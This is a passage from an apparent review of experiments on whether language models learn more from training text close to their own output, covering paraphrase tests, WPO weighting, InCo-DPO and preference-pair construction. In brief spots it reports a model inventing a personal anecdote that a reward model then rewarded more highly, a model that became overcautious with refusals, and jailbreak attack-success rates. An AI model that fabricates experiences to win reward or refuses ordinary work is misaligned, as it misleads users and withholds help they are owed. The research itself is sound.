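| Mistral, ECQA | 72.2 | 70.2 | 6.15 | 11.13 |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 42.4 | 38.0 | 2.21 | 4.19 |
| Llama 2, algebra | 15.3 | 13.1 | 2.36 | 4.35 |
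| Llama 2, ECQA | 65.5 | 65.4 | 5.11 | 7.69 |

Training on the more predictable set of answers gave higher scores in every comparison, though for Llama 2 on ECQA the difference was one question in a thousand. When Claude's answers replaced GPT-4's, the more predictable set again did better in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 10.7 points. Some of these gaps could be chance. For example, the gap for Llama 2 on the algebra test is about 17 of 752 problems. Chance is much less likely to explain all twelve results, even though the comparisons share test questions.

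### Did the paraphrases keep the content fixed?

Ren and colleagues write that the two sets differ only in style, but they report no check that each paraphrase kept the content of its original. They did tell GPT-4 to leave any mistakes uncorrected, so a wrong answer should have stayed wrong in the paraphrase.

The larger risk comes from sorting by perplexity. If GPT-4 omits a step when paraphrasing an answer, the next number becomes harder to predict, so that version probably lands in the high-perplexity set. A miscopied number would have the same effect. Even if paraphrasing damaged only a few answers, most of them would end up in the set that should do worse if the hypothesis is right.

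Another problem is that the more predictable set in the Claude results has the same perplexity and accuracy as Claude's original answers, to the last reported digit. The original must therefore have been the more predictable version almost every time, so the experiment mostly compares originals with paraphrases. Any model might learn less from paraphrases because reworked text is clumsier or less exact. A better test would rewrite unfamiliar text to make it more familiar.

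### Human solutions in a model's words

Ren and colleagues ran several tests that bear on this question. In one, GPT-4 was told to reword the human solutions without changing their logic. Here are Mistral's results on algebra, with other kinds of GPT-4 answers for comparison.

| Training answers | Perplexity | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human solutions | 5.83 | 163 | 20.6 |
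| Human solutions restated by GPT-4 | 3.51 | 267 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4's own solutions | 2.20 | 329 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4's step-by-step solutions | 2.25 | 452 | 23.9 |
| Human solutions expanded in detail by GPT-4 | 2.62 | 484 | 22.3 |

Restating the human solutions added ten points. Perplexity can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step solutions were much more predictable than the restated ones but helped Mistral far less. On GSM8K, restating slightly raised the solutions' perplexity, from 4.54 to 4.77, yet accuracy rose from 43.4% to 47.1%. Llama 2 showed the same pattern. The restated solutions were longer than the originals on both tasks, so GPT-4 probably spelled out steps that the human authors had skipped, which would mean the content changed too.

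In the next test, Mistral rewrote the human solutions without the stronger model, after seeing two of its own correct answers as examples of its style. It often introduced mathematical errors, so Ren and colleagues kept only rewrites with the right final answer. That left 91.2% of the ECQA answers, 73.7% of the GSM8K answers and 24% of the algebra answers.

On GSM8K, the rewritten solutions raised accuracy from 43.4% to 51.0%. However, the human baseline used all 1,000 problems, while the rewritten set contained only those that Mistral could restate without losing the correct answer. On algebra, training on solutions to the same 240 problems gave 17.4% accuracy with the human wording and 19.6% with Mistral's, a difference of about 17 test problems. This is the best-matched comparison in the paper, but it is too small to settle much. The filter also checked only final answers, so it could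 have passed faulty reasoning.

On ECQA, replacing the content of human explanations seemed to affect Mistral's score more than replacing their wording, though the comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size. Mistral scored 68.0% after training on human explanations and 69.0% after training on its own rewrites of them. It scored 58.6% after training on explanations it had composed itself, which were filtered to keep only those that reached the right choice. Ren and colleagues read these explanations and found that many reached the right choice through unsound reasoning.

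### Correcting as little as possible

Ren and colleagues also tried to combine familiar wording with correct content. Each small model answered the questions, and GPT-4 corrected the wrong answers with as few changes as possible. The researchers then trained each model on its own corrected answers and on the other model's. The scores below are averages over GSM8K, algebra, ECQA, and two sets of Python programming tasks (MBPP and HumanEval).

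| Training answers | Mistral (%) | Llama 2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's own answers | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| The trained model's answers, corrected | 46.8 | 33.2 |
| The other model's answers, corrected | 46.9 | 32.2 |

Ren and colleagues take the near-tie with GPT-4 as evidence for familiarity, because the corrected answers were shorter and should have been worse in content. GPT-4 also failed to fix some of the errors. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison between the two small models weakens it. Mistral learned equally well from its own corrected answers (perplexity 2.47) and Llama's (3.51). Llama 2 did about a point better on average with its own, leading by about three points on GSM8K and HumanEval and trailing by about two on MBPP. If familiarity helped here, it was mostly familiarity with text from chat models in general, with at most a small added benefit from the trained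 model's own style.

Another possible cause is that model-written answers resemble one another. In *SCAR* (2024), Li, Hua and colleagues argue that models learn more from a dataset with a consistent style. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite human answers to programming questions while keeping the meaning, then trained CodeLlama-7B on each version. It solved 26.6% of coding problems after training on the human answers and 29.8% after training on the rewrites, though the two sets had similar quality scores. Because one model rewrote answers from many people, the rewrites were more consistent and probably also more familiar. CodeLlama scored only 26.4% after training on a weaker model's own answers, which were about as consistent as GPT-3.5's but often wrong.

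### Equally predictable text with worse content

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar rewriting test on newer models. They told Gemma-2-27B, a chat model from Google, to paraphrase the human solutions in MATH, keeping them correct and adding no detail. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% on MATH-500 after training on the paraphrases and 17% after training on the originals. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% with the paraphrases and 30% with the originals. The paraphrases even did better than Gemma-2-27B's own correct solutions, which brought Gemma-2-9B to 34%.

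The paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, which seems unlikely to explain a gain of seven points. They may have added steps despite the instructions, or changed the wording in a way that barely affects average perplexity. Each score is also the highest that the model reached at any point in training, which makes small differences less reliable.

In the reverse experiment, Chandra and colleagues worsened the content of text that was already predictable. They mixed Gemma-2-27B's correct solutions with deliberately flawed ones that contained invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss in this table is the average negative log-probability per token before training, so lower values mean more predictable text.

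| Training solutions | Starting loss | Gemma-2-2B accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.86 | 17 |
| Gemma-2-27B, correct answers | 0.57 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-27B, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 0.55 | 18 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 0.58 | 12 |
| All deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8 |

All six machine-written sets were about equally predictable, yet accuracy ranged from 8% to 23%, a range much larger than the gain from paraphrasing. However, Gemma learned slightly more from solutions with wrong final answers than from correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to familiarity and partly to the many sound steps in those solutions. They found only minor problems in six of the ten wrong solutions they read, and fundamental flaws in four of ten "correct" ones. A wrong final answer is therefore a poor guide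 to how much of the reasoning is worth learning.

### Choosing training data by perplexity

Perplexity can be useful for choosing training data. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports that, across many models and tasks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce better results, and that topical similarity between the dataset and the test was a weaker predictor. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applies the same idea to each prompt by collecting answers from several sources and training on the one the base model assigns the highest probability. In both cases, perplexity doesn't isolate style, because the texts can differ in content as well as wording.

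Choosing training answers by self-aligned perplexity, which scores an answer after showing the model a sample of its own writing, improves accuracy a little. Ren, Chen and Liu tested this on 16 tasks with three models. Each task had several methods for generating training answers, such as asking Claude to answer directly or asking GPT-4o to work step by step. The researchers scored 50 examples from each method and trained on answers from the method with the lowest self-aligned perplexity. Average accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method and 63.5% for always using the single best method.

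In some cases, self-aligned perplexity corrected a bad choice made by ordinary perplexity. For Mistral on GSM8K, ordinary perplexity favoured Claude's direct answers, while self-aligned perplexity favoured step-by-step answers, which gave the better result (62.7% against 59.2%). Its ranking of the methods still agreed only moderately with their results, with a rank correlation of about 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure covers only the tasks on which additional training data made a clear difference.

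Average loss across all tokens can also obscure the loss on the tokens that matter. According to *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), models trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 had a lower training loss but generalised worse than models trained on traces from gpt-oss. The losses were close on tokens that carried key steps. R1's traces had a lower average loss because they contained far more tokens that the model could already predict almost perfectly and so learned very little from.

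Text close to what a model already writes can also be too easy. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that shorter examples, which were nearer to the model's own output, were easier to learn but not the best preparation for later reinforcement learning. Choosing data by the model's score straight after fine-tuning can therefore favour familiar examples that lead to worse results after reinforcement learning.

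### Equal likelihood, opposite effects

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge to likelihood as an explanation. The researchers generated text without prompts by giving a base model, which has learned only to predict text, a start-of-document marker and letting it continue from there. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens of such text from one of four sources.

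Training on the model's own text helped most. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came second. Text from Qwen3-8B helped less, although that model is more capable, and text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. The differences were clearest in reasoning and code.

Likelihood did not explain this order. At a sampling temperature of 1.25, Qwen's own text averaged a negative log-probability of 9.10 per token under the student and Llama's averaged 9.01, which made Llama's text marginally more familiar by that measure. Yet training on Qwen's text improved reasoning substantially, while Llama's left the student unchanged or worse. Text that Qwen wrote at a lower temperature was more predictable but sometimes less helpful.

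Those averages are extremely high. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to perplexities of about 9,000 and 8,200, compared with about 2 for GPT-4's maths solutions. Much of the text was probably incoherent, and two such corpora can have the same average for very different reasons. The experiment also didn't control the content or style of what the sources wrote. It is good evidence that average likelihood can fail to predict which text helps, but little evidence about what happens when someone rewords a sensible answer.

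Alemohammad and colleagues also checked whether Qwen's text was better for any student. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on it. Llama did no better than when trained on its own text, and did worse on two tests. This supports their view that a text's usefulness depends on the match between source and student. But Llama also gained little from its own text, and nothing in mathematics, so the reversed experiment is weaker evidence than the original. They suggest that text from a related model moves the student's weights in more useful directions, but they did not measure this.

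### Losses after imitating another model

In the experiments with Mistral and Gemma, the training and test questions came from the same tasks. In 2026, researchers studied how training affects abilities that the training data don't cover. They trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

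The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test answered with a single token. Some did much worse on competition maths, especially the harder problems. Removing the few maths questions from Alpaca made no difference.

Weak teachers explained only part of the decline, since Qwen models also got worse after imitating the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The perplexity of the teacher's text under the student correlated only weakly with how much the student got worse. For example, lists of three-digit numbers written by a small Llama model had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less damage.

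A little training on the student's own earlier chat answers usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those answers were unrelated to mathematics. Giving the student the opening of a solution written by its original version also helped. So the student still had most of its mathematical ability, and the training had changed how it approached problems. Qwen3 models trained with their separate reasoning mode off and tested with it on lost less performance, presumably because the imitation training had never been applied to their reasoning text.

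As a control to narrow down what had changed, the researchers told each student to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and trained it on them without that instruction. This training did little or no harm despite the drastic change in vocabulary and tone, except on the instruction-following test, which directly penalises some features of pirate style. Each student had written its own answers, so it probably kept its usual way of breaking a question into steps.

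The study did not test training on another model's answers after the student had reworded them. If the harm remained in that case, unfamiliar wording could not be the cause. The student's own answers brought back its wording, layout and working habits together, so the recovery doesn't show which of them mattered.

A large loss after imitation may partly reflect the training settings. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage that specialised fine-tuning did to general abilities. Still, the source of the text also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented in 2026, skills transferred better to other subjects when models trained on their own output, with either supervised or reinforcement learning. Training on outside text changed the models' internal representations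 and output much more.

### Surface style, reasoning habits or shared lineage?

These results point more towards reasoning habits than surface style. The researchers who trained models on Alpaca call the cause an unfamiliar "reasoning style". They use the term for a model's usual phrases, the order of its steps, its checks and the way it splits up a problem. If style means only how an answer expresses fixed claims and reasoning, most of these are content.

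The wording of training text can matter even when a model wrote the text itself. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied models that learn from answers they wrote with extra information in the prompt, such as hints about the solution. The models expressed less doubt in their reasoning when they had this information. Training on those answers taught them to express less doubt in general, and their scores on unfamiliar maths problems fell by up to 40%. Phrases such as "let me check that" can affect more than tone, because a language model often starts a check by writing one.

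Work on teaching by example increasingly treats familiarity as a separate question from quality. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes the content of a reasoning trace from how easily a particular student model can use it. In its method, the student attempts a problem and the attempt is then repaired using evidence, much like the minimal corrections to Mistral's answers. Four students learned more from the repaired attempts than from the original traces or final answers alone. This supports the method, but it doesn't show how much familiarity contributed, because the repairs improved the content.

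Wang (2026) makes a stronger claim for familiar style in *TraceForge*. Wang kept Claude Fable 5's answers to 5,000 coding tasks but replaced the reasoning that preceded them. The new reasoning came from a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the family. A smaller Qwen student trained on this version scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two Python benchmarks, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable's original reasoning.

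The first of those gaps is six problems out of 164. Wang trained each student once, and the HumanEval+ score with Fable's reasoning ranged from 33.5% to 66.5% during training, so the final gap could easily be different in another run. The replacement reasoning was also new, not a rewording of Fable's, so the comparison doesn't isolate style, as Wang acknowledges. The paper also advertises a service that supplies such traces.

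The same experiment suggests that shared lineage alone is not a sufficient explanation. The student scored only 47.0% and 24.6% when it learned from Qwen3.8-Max's own reasoning and answers, even though that text came from the student's own model family. Wang reports that this student increasingly got stuck in loops. In the experiment without prompts, however, text from a closely related model worked better than text from a more capable but more distantly related one. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also suggests that, among several teachers, the one whose reasoning was closest to the student's reinforced the student's existing habits.

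Lineage can affect training only through the text, since that is all the student is trained on. Related models tend to share vocabulary, knowledge and ways of working through a problem, and any of these could make their text easier to learn from. The paraphrasing experiments are consistent with some effect from wording alone, perhaps a few points on mathematics and close to nothing on commonsense questions. None of them confirmed that the reasoning stayed the same line by line, so even that estimate may include some effect from content.

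## Can outside answers be made to look like the model's own, and does the gain follow?

If familiarity explains why a model learns well from its own answers, outside pairs should work about as well once they are close enough to the model's usual output. Researchers have tried to reduce the distance by having the model finish or rewrite outside answers, giving familiar pairs more weight, and training the model on the outside text first. They designed these methods to raise scores, and most of the methods change content as well as wording.

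### Finishing an answer that a stronger model began

Wang and colleagues proposed InCo-DPO after comparing a model's own pairs with pairs from much larger models. A stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B, writes only the first two, four or eight tokens of an answer, and the model being trained writes the rest. The reward model ArmoRM then picks the best and worst of five such answers, as before, and the model is trained on that pair with ordinary DPO. The model samples its continuations at a temperature of 0.6, rather than the 0.8 used for its own answers, to keep them closer to its most likely wording.

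Here are the results with UltraFeedback prompts. Consistency measures how predictable the answers are to the trained model, whose own text usually scores above 0.9. The last two columns are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Model | Pairs | Average reward | Consistency | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
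| Llama-3-8B | Outside | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Own | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Continued | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Outside | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Own | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewritten | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Continued | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

For Gemma, the continued answers have almost the same average reward as Qwen's complete answers but are far more predictable, and they raised the AlpacaEval score by 6.1 points more. They are about as predictable as Gemma's own answers but have a higher reward, and they raised the score by 3.5 points more than those did. So both closeness to Gemma's own answers and measured quality seem to help. But Gemma generates everything after the first few tokens, including the facts, the arguments and their order, so closeness here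 includes content as well as phrasing.

The borrowed opening can also change the content. One prompt asked for a time when the answerer had made a difference to someone's life. The model's own answer was that a language model has no personal experiences, and the reward model ArmoRM gave it 0.08. When the answer began with the borrowed words "A few years ago", the model invented a story about tutoring a girl called Sarah, and ArmoRM gave it 0.23.

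Wang and colleagues chose short openings because the reward of an answer's first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward of the whole answer. Some of that correlation is unavoidable because the opening is part of the answer and some answers are shorter than 100 tokens. Still, average reward rose quickly over the first ten borrowed tokens, then slowly up to 50, and fell with longer openings. Consistency fell steadily as openings grew, and win rates were highest with two to ten tokens.

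The lower temperature doesn't explain the gain over Gemma's own pairs. Gemma still scored 70.6% with continuations sampled at 0.8. It scored highest at 0.7 (72.4%), even though those answers were less predictable than the ones at 0.5 (70.9%). These differences are small for a test with 805 prompts. Tuning may also have contributed, because Wang and colleagues searched for good learning rates and opening lengths for InCo-DPO but took the settings for the model's own pairs from earlier work.

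In the most striking result, Gemma scored only 57.2% after training on Athene-70B's complete answers, but 70.1% after training on its own continuations of Athene's openings. Whatever made Athene's answers hard to learn from was mostly in the text after the first few tokens, where Gemma replaced both the wording and the content.

### Rewriting in the model's own words

Rewriting could be a better test, because it might change an answer's wording while keeping its claims. Wang and colleagues gave Gemma each Qwen answer as a reference and had it write a new one. The rewritten answers had the same average reward as Qwen's, and their consistency rose from 0.54 to 0.68. After training on them, Gemma did as well as it had with its own pairs. This appears to support familiarity as the explanation, since the score rose by 2.6 points when the text became more familiar and measured quality stayed the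 same.

However, the prompt told Gemma to improve the reference with its own knowledge, watch for errors, and not simply copy the text. In the example about helping someone, Qwen's answer described a 12-year-old girl named Maria, and the rewrite described a boy named Alex. Two sets of answers can have the same average reward but make quite different claims. If familiarity was the cause, it is also odd that closing little more than a third of the consistency gap recovered the whole score gap.

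Rewriting by a weak model can also make answers worse, as the mathematical errors in Mistral's rewrites of human solutions showed. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, found the same problem when training a small web-browsing agent by imitation. The agent completed 33.0% of its tasks after learning from a stronger model's corrections in that model's usual style, 41.1% when the stronger model imitated the agent's style, and 25.9% when the agent restyled the corrections itself.

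Some methods give the model guidance and let it write the chosen answer from scratch. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (Zhao and Li, 2025) has an outside model point out an error in the trained model's image description with a short hint. The trained model then answers again with the hint in its prompt, and the new answer is chosen over the first. Because the method is meant to correct errors, the two answers necessarily differ in content. Zhao and Li call the pairs strictly on-policy, but DPO trains on the new answer without the hint, and an answer that was likely with the hint may be unlikely without it.

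The refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* raise the same difficulty. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget earlier abilities. Training on the model's own refusals avoided both problems, as the familiarity explanation predicts, but the report gives no figures for the comparison. The switch also meant that the model wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, whereas before it had written only the rejected ones.

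Training on text that is familiar to the model may not improve it if the preference labels are wrong. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used a model's own answers to update its knowledge, and success depended on how many of the rejected answers were factually correct. When most of them were, DPO and two related methods failed to beat the model they started from.

No preference-training study published by December 2026 appears to have had the trained model reword both answers in outside pairs and then checked that their content stayed the same. *StageWell* (2026), on Chinese support dialogues, controlled its rewrites more strictly than most, with a prompt to change only one aspect of a reply and keep the core meaning. But the rewriter was a separate agent, and its task was to improve the reply, so the resulting pairs don't test familiarity.

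### Giving familiar pairs more weight

Weighted preference optimization avoids the risk of a bad rewrite because it leaves every answer as it is. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each of its answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

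Here $m$ is the DPO margin, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The weight is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals 1 divided by the answer's perplexity. Training recomputes it from the current model at every step and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient.

For example, one pair at the start of training is about the rice division and another is about converting grams of rice into cups. The model usually writes lists.

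| Pair | Perplexity of each answer | Combined weight | Share of total weight, DPO | Share of total weight, WPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division, as lists | 1.25 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 50% | 80% |
| Conversion, in plain prose | 2.5 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 50% | 20% |

Neither text has changed, but the pair that teaches division now counts four times as much as the pair that teaches conversion. If the second pair had high perplexity because of its plain prose, WPO has reduced the influence of both the unfamiliar wording and the lesson on conversion. If the perplexity was high because the model hasn't learned what a cup of rice weighs, WPO has reduced the influence of a fact the model needed. Any gain from WPO could therefore come from style, from a different selection of content, or from both.

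The default version, which also supplies the consistency figures for InCo-DPO, divides each token's probability by the probability that a token sampled from the model would have on average:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\Big)$$

The denominator sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.46, and the tokens score 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. Dividing by this sum adjusts for positions where even the model's own text would be hard to predict. Like perplexity, the score doesn't separate style from content.

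With UltraFeedback's outside pairs, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 20.6% under DPO to 24.4% for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each figure is an average over five runs. Without the adjustment in the denominator, Mistral scored 22.0%. When Wang and colleagues applied WPO to Gemma's rewritten pairs, the AlpacaEval score rose from 68.4% to 75.7%. With the more familiar continued pairs, it rose only from 71.9% to 73.1%. The larger gain on the less familiar pairs is consistent with WPO correcting for unfamiliar text.

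In the same experiments, Llama trained on continued pairs scored 37.4% with WPO and 50.6% with DPO. This gap is unexpected because the pairs were already familiar and most weights should have started near 1. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO makes Llama forget earlier abilities. But their WPO run also used a different learning rate, $\beta$ and opening length, so the weighting may not be the cause.

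Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap between outside and own data. With WPO, Llama did better with its own pairs, while Mistral did slightly better with outside ones, which they attribute to the poor quality of Mistral's own answers. The Llama result means that this form of closeness wasn't enough. It doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation, because WPO can give an unfamiliar answer less weight but can't make it familiar. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, the method changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's objective. The model can therefore still learn any style contrast within a pair.

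### What else the weights could be doing

Zhou and colleagues derive WPO from an imagined procedure in which the current model generates random pairs and keeps those labelled in the dataset, so that each pair appears in proportion to the product of its answers' probabilities. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects that a correct adjustment also has to divide by the text's probability under the model that wrote the data. Otherwise, answers that model wrote often are still overrepresented. WPO's weight would be right only if that model produced all answers with equal probability. WPO also replaces the whole answer's probability with a per-token average, which moves it further from its derivation. WPO is therefore better understood as a preference for predictable pairs than as a simulation of on-policy data.

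Some of WPO's gain could also come from its weights changing during training. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and WPO's weights fall with them, so pairs that training has already pushed down count for less as it continues. This would fit the results when Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral for five passes over the data. DPO's results dropped sharply after the second pass, while WPO's held steady. Fixing each weight at its starting value would have shown how much of the gain came from favouring familiar pairs and how much from the weights falling during training.

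Some results suggest that the weights affect more than chat style. After training on a mixture of its own and GPT-4 Turbo's answers, Llama solved 75.1% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems with DPO and 66.7% with WPO. With outside pairs alone, the figures were 74.7% and 72.0%. Mistral's results were mixed, so WPO doesn't always harm mathematics. WPO could have changed which skills Llama practised or how it laid out its working.

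*OptProver* (2026), on formal theorem proving, applies a similar idea to individual tokens by reducing the influence of those with high perplexity. This could remove much of the noise from unfamiliar phrasing. In the rice problem, though, "75" is an improbable token for a model that would have written "70", so the same rule would weaken the correction.

### Which of the two answers needs to be familiar?

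Zhou and colleagues also tested each weight alone. Weighting pairs only by the rejected answer's probability worked about as well as full WPO. Weighting them only by the chosen answer's probability worked worse than full WPO every time, and worse than plain DPO in most settings.

If models simply learned best by imitating familiar text, weighting by the chosen answer should have helped, but it didn't. The chosen answers that a small model finds most predictable may be nearest its own level, while the best answers come from stronger models and get less weight. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered most, so weaker content could have cancelled any benefit from familiar wording.

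The benefit of familiar rejected answers fits the squeezing effect described earlier, in which lowering the probability of text the model almost never writes concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely. Ren proposes making the rejected answers more likely before DPO begins, so that DPO causes less squeezing. Familiar rejected answers are also more likely to contain mistakes the model really makes, and any benefit from that would come from content rather than style.

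One of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows that a familiar rejected answer isn't enough to produce the gain. They always used the stronger model's answer as the chosen one and the trained model's answer as the rejected one, and dropped any pair in which the stronger model's answer had the lower reward. This worked worse than training only on pairs of the trained model's own answers, though they give no figures. They suggest that the trained model's answers were sometimes better and that rejecting them added noise, but their filter should already have removed those cases, at least judging by ArmoRM's scores. Another explanation is that the trained model could lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' answers apart, because the stronger model's answer was always chosen, whereas in the ordinary version either could be.

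### Bringing the model to the text

The distance can also be closed from the other side, by training the model on outside answers before DPO. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, did this with LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. GPT-4V corrected the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on these corrections and on reference answers, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for DPO on the same material. These are the percentages of descriptions with hallucinated content on the AMBER benchmark:

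| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO relies heavily on on-policy data. But fine-tuning also taught the model the corrected content, and on its own it removed about a third of the hallucinations. If familiarity helps, DPO should achieve more after fine-tuning than without it. For the 7B model, DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 12.1 points without prior fine-tuning and by 11.6 points with it, so the gains from the two steps were roughly additive. For the 13B model, the reduction from DPO doubled from 4.3 points to 8.6 with prior fine-tuning. The 13B result gives some support to the idea that familiar text makes DPO more effective, but the 7B result gives little unless the reductions are measured as proportions.

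*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) also reports that plain DPO on another model family's pairs converged slowly, and that fine-tuning on the chosen answers first made training more stable. That comparison has the same confound, because fine-tuning teaches the content of the chosen answers as well as their style.

### Changing only the tone

In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a small student project from a Stanford course, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) tried to change style while keeping content. They had Gemma 3 12B rewrite UltraFeedback's chosen answers in authoritative, persuasive and sycophantic styles, left the rejected answers unchanged, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on each resulting set.

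Each model was scored by how often it beat the project's other models in accuracy on a group of standard benchmarks. The persuasive version won 68% of these comparisons, the sycophantic version 40% and the authoritative version 30%. The model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs won 56%, but its training used a much higher $\beta$ and two passes over the data, while the restyled runs stopped after 100 steps, so only the three restyled versions are comparable with one another.

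Their ranking depends on the test. In a separate comparison with the base model on 50 prompts, a reward model preferred the authoritative version 54% of the time, the persuasive one 40% and the sycophantic one 26%. The students prompted Gemma to preserve the original information but did not report checking whether it did, and a flattering rewrite can easily leave out facts.

Even with perfect rewrites, the project would have tested style contrast more than familiarity. Every chosen answer had the new tone and the rejected answers did not, so tone alone was often enough to tell them apart. The students had shortened the restyled runs because the models were learning style at the expense of content and their output was degenerating.

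## Can the pairs be solved by recognising who wrote each answer?

In the Stanford project, tone often indicated which answer was chosen. A dataset has the same weakness whenever one source writes the chosen answers and another writes the rejected ones, but then everything distinctive about each source's writing indicates the choice, not only tone. A quick way to check for this is to hide the text of both answers, keep only the names of their sources, and measure how often the names alone predict which answer was chosen.

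Suppose authors $A$ and $B$ meet in $n_{AB}$ of a dataset's $N$ pairs, and $A$ wrote the chosen answer in a share $q_{AB}$ of them. The best guess from the names is right in a share equal to the larger of $q_{AB}$ and $1-q_{AB}$, so over the whole dataset

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{author}}=\sum_{A,B}\frac{n_{AB}}{N}\,\max(q_{AB},\,1-q_{AB})$$

Suppose a dataset has 600 pairs of GPT-4o against Llama, of which GPT-4o wins 90%, and 400 pairs of Llama against Qwen, of which Llama wins 55%. Using only the models' names and always picking the one that wins more often in each matchup would predict 76% of the labels. If Llama had written both answers in every pair, using the names would be no better than chance.

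The model in training sees no author names, so it can use authorship only if it can infer the author from the text. This is nearly always possible when the answers come from two different chat models, but almost never when both are samples from one model. When the author can be inferred and also predicts the label, DPO can lower its loss without teaching the model what makes an answer better, though only training runs can show whether this happens.

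### Seven ways to build the same dataset

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs in seven ways for six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 100,000 chat and safety examples, then trained it with DPO on pairs for 10,000 prompts.

With general prompts from UltraFeedback, the choice hardly affected average scores on five general benchmarks, which stayed within two percentage points of each other for each model. Some individual benchmark scores differed more, but these differences cancelled out in the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU when it was trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, and 43% when it was trained on its own answers alone. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 50% with the first method and 39% with the second.

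The results differed sharply with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate is the share of responses rated 5, so lower is better.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What decides the label | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
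| Dataset's chosen answer | Model's own | Source | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Source | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Larger open models | Model's own | Source | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Dataset's chosen answer | Dataset's rejected answer | People | 0.27 | 0.26 |
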